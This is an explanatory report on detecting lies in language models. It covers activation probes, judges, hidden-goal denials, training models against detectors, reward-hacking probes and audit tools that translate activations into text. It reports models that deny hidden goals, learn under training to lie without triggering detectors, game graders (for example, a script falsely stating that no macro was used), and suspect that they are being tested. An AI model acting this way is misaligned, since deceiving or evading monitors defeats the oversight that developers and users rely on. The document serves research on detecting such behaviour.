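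For the 13 trained models, each test set mixed questions about the hidden behavior with similar questions that the model had no reason to lie about. A gender model, for instance, was also asked whether it knew the user's age. The figures below are medians, except the judge's figures for prompted lies, which are its scores on the two base models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
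|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Reasoning judge | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 | not given | not given |

Cooney and Africa present the prompted medians as results for the same base models. Their individual scores for those two models differ somewhat (0.88 and 0.93 for the Did-You-Lie probe, 0.76 and 0.80 for the unrelated questions), but the drop is large either way.

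The judge's 0.82 doesn't show that reading a model's reasoning is a reliable way to catch trained-in lies. Cooney and Africa kept only replies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, and the judge reads that same reasoning. Replies whose reasoning also hid the belief would have been excluded, and the judge could well miss those lies.

The probes rank replies better than one would expect from their balanced accuracy. Both have AUROCs of 0.75, so they still score most lies above most honest replies, but a threshold set on ordinary replies no longer separates lies from honest replies well. Because the two probes rank replies equally well, the Did-You-Lie probe's advantage over the instruction-pair probe comes from where its scores fall relative to the threshold. The original work on the instruction-pair probe also had a threshold problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' released code set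 the threshold using individual tokens, although the probe scores whole replies. When Cooney and Africa corrected this, the share of role-play lies the probe caught fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Training also does not explain the whole drop. Cooney and Africa gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the gender prompts, so it told the same lies without fine-tuning. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions were already at chance (balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51), so they fail on this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted lies and lower on the trained gender models. That difference is the best evidence that training makes lies harder to detect, but it comes from one detector and one kind of secret.

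The models in these experiments were trained to imitate replies to a prompt, so their lies may still resemble prompted ones. Lies that a model develops another way could be easier or harder to find. The models also weren't trained to evade the detectors. Cooney and Africa conclude that existing detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs but might contribute to a wider audit.

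### Detectors trained on disputed labels

Detectors may also transfer poorly because they learn from lies written for the model instead of lies the model produced on its own. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* with about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. They used neutral questioning to find candidate lies and checked whether the model kept to its answer when asked "Are you sure?"

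GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. In the setting that tested whether models defend their own earlier statements, 46% of the labels changed. Many cases where a model seemed to be agreeing with a user turned out to be random variation, because adding the user's opinion sometimes moved answers away from it too.

The reviewed labels are also uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all 10 cases of flattering a user, but on only 7 of 10 cases where a model had misdescribed its own reasoning. With so few cases, 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 35% to 93%. GPT-5's instructions were to judge content without inferring intent, and to count omissions and misleading truths as lies, so the labels cover more than assertions the tested model believes to be false.

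Hopkins and colleagues used language models as detectors instead of activation probes. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half. On new examples of the training types, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the types left out of training, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Training on lies that the tested models had produced themselves therefore didn't solve the problem of transfer to new lie types. Detection seems to have transferred between types that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models denying that they could read pictures made of text characters also caught models playing chess badly on purpose, since both involve pretending to lack an ability. Training on factual lies didn't help detectors catch lies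 in role-play.

Some of the responses labeled as lies may contain no deception for a detector to find. In one setting, example questions taught the model that a star marks the correct answer. When the star appeared on a wrong answer, the model often chose it and gave reasons drawn from the subject matter. Hopkins and colleagues labeled this a lie about how the model reached its answer. But they acknowledge that the process that produces the explanation may have no information about the star's role, in which case the model is making up a plausible reason without concealing anything.

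GPT-5 assigned the lie labels by reading transcripts. When simply asked to classify lies, Qwen3-235B matched those labels with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. This result mainly shows that two capable models give similar answers about what looks like a lie. It is weaker evidence that most of the labels are correct.

### Models trained to withhold facts

Models that nobody built as test cases, such as Chinese models trained to censor politically sensitive subjects, avoid some of these problems. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about such subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts collected from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model.

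There is good evidence that the Qwen models know these facts. They sometimes gave correct answers without any special technique. The smaller model revealed 26% of the facts over ten attempts at each question. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. The fine-tuning data contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

But a model can know what an uncensored source would say without believing it. One of the most effective techniques used a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official answer, then had the model continue after the words "Unbiased AI:". A model that has read both accounts could write either one without believing it. The 73% also measures what the model can retrieve, not what it represented internally when it gave a particular false answer.

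Asking the models to classify their own answers worked well when Casademunt and colleagues presented the answers as another model's. The models were almost as accurate as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking directly whether the last response had been inaccurate was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Linear probes trained on instruction pairs did about as well as asking on the smaller model and worse on the larger one, but needed less compute. But all of these results use labels for whether an answer was accurate, so a good fact-checker with no information about the models' beliefs would score just as well.

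### A competition to catch lies

The Aletheia's Quest competition, which Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran in July 2026, showed the strength of fact-checking. Teams had to find lies by versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super. The organizers identified the lies by repeatedly asking neutral questions. In one track, teams could use only the conversation, a small trusted model (Qwen 3.5 9B) and further questions to the suspect model. In the other, they could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities.

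EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, led for most of the month but lost first place in both tracks to SAIN Groningen on the last day. The table gives average AUROCs on the public validation data. The final ranking depended on hidden test data, and those results were still pending when EleutherAI published its account.

| Entry | Conversation only | With access to internals |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 0.758 | 0.644 |
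| EleutherAI | 0.926 | 0.945 |
| SAIN Groningen | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |

EleutherAI's method was mostly fact-checking. The trusted model answered the question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrote the reply as a list of claims and judged whether any were false or misleading. It judged each reply twice, swapping the order of the options "honest" and "deceptive" to cancel any preference for the first one. For the other track, EleutherAI added the suspect model's own verdict on its transcript and a linear probe, which it used only when the transcript involved tools and contained no claims to check. EleutherAI trained the probe to distinguish lies from honest replies given after the same instruction to lie, so the probe couldn't rely on the instruction to tell them apart. SAIN Groningen used a fine-tuned model and extensive prompting.

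EleutherAI relied so little on probes because they were erratic. After the competition, it tested five of them on varied deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one other.

The labels also had problems. EleutherAI criticizes the competition's definition of a lie, taken from Liars' Bench, for ignoring whether the speaker intends to mislead anyone. In one example from the benchmark, a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The definition counts this as a lie even though it wouldn't mislead anyone.

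A judge can also find real lies without evidence of what the suspect believes. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then gave all of them the same reply, that the model didn't know. As with Al Zami and colleagues' identical denials, the wording couldn't separate the lies from the honest replies, yet three judges who read only the text had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge. Checking whether a judge could answer the question itself predicted the label even better, at about 0.82. So a probe that detects false denials of knowledge may be detecting only what an outsider could guess. The judges did no better than chance when the denial was about the suspect model itself, with no outside fact to check. Cooney and Africa's trained models tell lies of this kind.

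## What evidence would support a claim about alignment?

Even if a probe did catch such lies, the chatbot's developer would need several more inferences to claim that the chatbot is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend. Each claim in the table depends on the evidence for the claims above it and needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| The two classes separate. | Score new examples of the same kind. | The probe has memorized its training data. |
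| The separation survives controls. | Hold prompts, wording and length fixed, and compare with random directions and a reader of the text. | The probe detects the setting or the wording. |
| It transfers. | Test on subjects, styles and kinds of lie absent from training. | The probe works only on data like its training data. |
| The model uses it. | Steer and ablate, with random directions of equal size as controls. | The reading may accompany the answer without affecting it. |
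| It tracks belief. | Find cases where the model is mistaken, and set tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it. | The probe may detect truth or common opinion. |
| It marks lies the model chose. | Remove the reason to lie and check whether the model stops. Include honest mistakes and fiction. | The probe flags errors, habits or role-play. |
| It still does so after further training. | Repeat the tests on each new version. | Earlier results don't apply to the new model. |
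| The model's wider conduct is safe. | Test what the model does, including in settings it takes for real use. | The model can be honest and still do harm. |

Each claim added to such a chain lowers confidence in the whole. A developer who is 90% sure of each of eight claims, given the ones before it, can be only about 43% sure (0.9⁸) that all eight are true.

A developer needs the steering test to explain why the chatbot answers as it does, but not to monitor it, because the signal a monitor reads can accompany an answer without affecting it, as in Ghosh's experiment.

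### Denials of a hidden goal

The activation probes that Cooney and Africa tested did badly on lies that models were trained to tell. Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with seven of the same models and an eighth of their own. They asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal. A denial was a lie if the question named the model's real goal, and honest if it named a goal the model didn't have. The probes separated the lies from the honest denials with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that assume the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that makes deliberate mistakes in math.

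Each model had trained on the subject of its real goal, so a probe might be detecting a familiar subject instead of a lie. The eighth model helps to check this. If its system prompt says that the user is a business customer, it steers users who ask about renting computer chips toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denies having this goal. If the prompt says that the user is on the free tier, it behaves like the original model. Although the subject is the same in both cases, at a threshold with a 2% false alarm rate the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users.

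Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe worked correctly, but a developer who audited the model only through free accounts would have missed the goal. The AUROC for the math model also depended on context, rising from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behavior.

These tests used a separate probe for each finished model, so they don't show that a probe made before the goal was trained in would still work afterward. Post-training can change the geometry, as Ying and colleagues found for sycophancy.

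### Why honest answers are not enough

Hopkins and colleagues point out that a lie detector scores only assertions. A model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false. The used-car chatbot could describe every collision accurately while copying buyers' bank details to an outside server. It could admit to a harmful aim when asked and continue to pursue it. It could also believe that a car with faulty brakes is safe.

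A lie also does not establish that a model is misaligned. Gemma gave wrong answers to someone who claimed to be building a bioweapon, but it may have done so to prevent harm.

A developer can learn a lot by asking a model about its aims and past actions, but only if the model answers honestly. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's deception team argues that without reliable ways to detect deception, developers can't trust evaluations to reveal a model's true dispositions. Hopkins and colleagues argue more modestly that a reliable lie detector would make hiding harder but would not make a model aligned, and that it would help only if operators could correct what it found.

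Even an honest model's reports about itself may not predict how it would act in an unfamiliar situation, so claims about its behavior need to be tested by observing what it does. A developer could check whether an agent stays within its permissions when exceeding them would help it finish a task, and whether this changes when monitoring appears to be off.

### One lie in a thousand replies

Suppose a chatbot lies in one of every 1,000 replies, and a detector catches 47% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies. The lie rate is an assumption, but the 47% is the best result at a 1% false-alarm rate in Al Zami and colleagues' comparison. In 100,000 replies, the results would be as follows.

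| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Honest replies | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,046 | 98,954 | 100,000 |

Only 47 of the 1,046 alarms, or 4.5%, are lies. The detector correctly classifies 99% of honest replies, but honest replies are so common that the 1% it flags by mistake far outnumber the lies it catches.

A reply that triggers no alarm could still be a lie. Before the reading, the odds of a lie are 100 to 99,900. A clean reading multiplies them by the share of lies the detector misses, divided by the share of honest replies it passes:

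(100 / 99,900) × (0.53 / 0.99) = 53 / 98,901

The odds fall from 1 in 999 to about 1 in 1,866, so a clean reading only about halves them.

A detector with a very high AUROC can still miss many cases of deception when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents under pressure to deceive, reports tests of probes that used the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to classify transcripts from another, Google's Gemini. The probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs containing falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. False alarms also add up over a run, since each turn can cause one. If errors are independent and occur on 1% of harmless turns, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 such turns is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

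How much many clean readings add to a single one depends on whether the detector's errors are correlated. If the detector missed each lie independently, a model that told ten lies would escape detection with a probability of 0.53¹⁰, or about 0.2%. But errors across one model's replies may be correlated. If the detector caught every lie of some kinds and none of the others, for the same 47% overall, a model that told the same kind of lie ten times would escape with a probability of 53%, and ten clean readings would be no more informative than one. The Bird Labs model's denials to free users are a realistic example, because nearly all of them passed, probably for the same reason.

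### A reason to look, or proof of belief

Cooney and Africa distinguish two hopes for lie detection. The weak hope is for a detector that is one tool among many in an audit. Such a detector could be useful even if it responded to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehavior. The strong hope is for a detector that supports confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model cooperates.

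The detector in the example could fulfill the weak hope. Reviewers who read its 1,046 alarms would find 47 lies, whereas 1,046 replies chosen at random would contain about one. They could also combine the detector with other evidence, such as a monitor that reads the text. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of lies and 5% of honest replies, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's. It would flag about 42 lies and 50 honest replies among the 1,046 alarms, so nearly half of the replies flagged by both tools would be lies. The gain would be smaller if both made the same mistakes, for instance by reacting to any mention of deception.

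The strong hope requires much lower error rates. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, a detector that catches 47% of lies must flag fewer than about one in 2,100 honest replies for an alarm to be more likely right than wrong. For the absence of an alarm to cut the odds of a lie a hundredfold, the detector must miss only about 1% of lies. Those rates must also hold for kinds of lie it hasn't been tested on. Cooney and Africa consider this out of reach for current methods.

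### Putting a detector into training

If a detector can find lies, a developer may want to use it to train the model to stop lying. Cundy and Gleave tested a cautious version of this idea in 2025, and *Avoiding AI Deception* is FAR.AI's account of the work. They created 65,000 simulated conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply, and trained Llama 3 models in four steps:

1. Train a detector to recognize deceptive replies, using 5% of the pairs.
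2. Run it on the replies and flag the suspicious ones.
3. Have a careful labeler judge flagged replies and a gullible one judge the rest.
4. Train the model to produce the kind of reply the labelers prefer.

The labelers were simulated by a formula. A truthful reply has a value of 1, an unflagged lie 2 and a flagged lie −1. The labeler then prefers the lie to the truth with probability

e^(value of lie) / (e^(value of lie) + e^(value of truth))

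which is 73% for an unflagged lie and 12% for a flagged one. If the detector flags 65% of lies, a lie wins 0.65 × 12% + 0.35 × 73% = 33% of comparisons, so the labels favor honesty two to one.

Training models against a lie detector did not always make them honest. Models trained with GRPO, a method in which a model learns from replies it generates itself, lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught 60% to 70% of lies, and less than 25% of the time when it caught more than 80%. When training and testing used the same detection threshold, the models that still lied almost always did so without triggering the detector. Optimizing a model against a detector can therefore remove the signal the detector relies on.

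Models trained with DPO, which learns from ready-made pairs of replies, lied about half as often on average as those trained with GRPO. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, strengthening the penalty for drifting away from the original, honest model reduced lying from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. FAR.AI recommends using only detectors that catch more than 90% of lies. The detector in the base-rate example could reach that figure with a lower threshold, but it would then flag many more honest replies.

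*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models with up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of replies from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high. If the detector still caught 99% of lies after training, at most 1% of replies would be undetected lies, even if the model lied every time. The detector therefore caught a much smaller share of lies after training than before, unless GPT-4o, which judged the replies, mislabeled many honest ones as lies or the final test used a laxer threshold.

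The method's accuracy also depends on the detector's training data. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues compared false alarms at thresholds that caught 90% of lies. A detector trained on the same kind of conversation flagged 0.3% of honest replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One trained on MASK flagged 3.7%, and one trained on simple true and false statements flagged 14%. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, detectors trained on other data flagged 43% to 67% of honest replies. The lies in these experiments all contradicted facts in the conversation, so a monitor that read the text could have caught them more easily.

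In both studies, the detector affected only the labels. A more direct approach is to make a probe's score part of the reward. Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced such a technique in November 2026, according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. In one test, Goodfire gave models math puzzles and told them not to open a file containing the answers. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time, and Goodfire used a probe to penalize this. The company claims this sharply reduced cheating, but it has tested the technique only on models about 1/300 the size of the most advanced ones. In another project, Goodfire ran the probes on a frozen copy of the model to keep the model in training from learning to evade them.

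A detector that has influenced training no longer provides independent evidence about the resulting model. The developer should keep at least one other test out of training, ideally one that uses a different signal.

### Probes for cheating

Laboratories already use activations for narrower purposes than proving honesty. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* described probes for reward hacking, which is when a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs.

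When cheating is this common, alarms are far more reliable than in the example of rare lies. If half of all runs involve cheating and a detector catches 47% of them while flagging 1% of the others, 98% of its alarms will be correct. Even an imperfect probe could then help developers stop a run in progress or find tasks that are impossible to complete honestly.

Goodfire found a direction associated with cheating by taking a difference of means on simple, artificial coding examples. Its researchers then searched for internet text that strongly activated the direction, and found passages about computers designed to do well on speed tests and about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. These passages don't resemble the coding examples, which supports the idea that the direction represents gaming a measure. But the passages only describe cheating,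 so the direction might also respond when a model discusses cheating or decides against it.

Goodfire reports that the reward-hacking probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's reasoning. These results support using the probes to find cheating, but not to detect lies, because Goodfire's definition of reward hacking includes behavior that need not involve a false statement, such as copying a memorized solution when told to work one out. The results also don't show that a run the probes don't flag is safe in other ways.

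### Turning activations into text

Anthropic uses activations in audits before it releases a model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that translates an activation into a written explanation. One copy of the model writes the explanation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction ĥ close to the original h, and measure success by

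variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method doesn't require anyone to choose a label such as "lie" in advance, so it can suggest explanations an auditor wouldn't have thought to test. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think Claude noticed the discrepancy, not that it planned to deceive. Tracing the computation with a separate method supported this account by showing that Claude had worked out the answer before using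 the tool and relied on that answer more than on the tool's result.

A case from Claude Mythos Preview looks more like intentional deception. The model had to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a variable to its script stating that it hadn't. The explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model never mentioned that in its written output. Anyone can check that the statement in the script is false, but the evidence that it was meant to mislead comes from the explanations.

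Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a causal test. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one activation, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering along a random vector did. The result is good evidence that the explanation captured something the model used in that artificial task, but it doesn't validate every other explanation.

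The most direct use for alignment is to check whether a model suspects it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test might act differently in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion in 16% of runs of a coding test for destructive actions, although the model never voiced it. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

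Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by making test prompts more realistic and by steering the model toward or away from representing a test. The readings moved in the expected direction or, for some of the rewritten prompts, stayed the same. They warn that 16% is useful for comparing settings but isn't the model's own estimate of the chance that it is being tested. The measure can also respond to the subject of a conversation. It flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

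Explanations can also be wrong. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that explanations' claims about general topics in the text are right about 64% of the time, but their claims about specific quotes or numbers are right only 24% of the time. Auditors can check such claims against the text, but they have no comparable way to check a claim about what the model was thinking. Anthropic therefore looks for repeated themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

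One experiment tested whether an automated auditor could find a known hidden motive in the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of runs when it could read the explanations, and in less than 3% when it couldn't. Explanations from a later layer didn't mention reward models. If an auditor that could read the explanations never reported a motive that wasn't there, finding nothing in one run would lower the odds of a hidden motive by only 12% to 15%.
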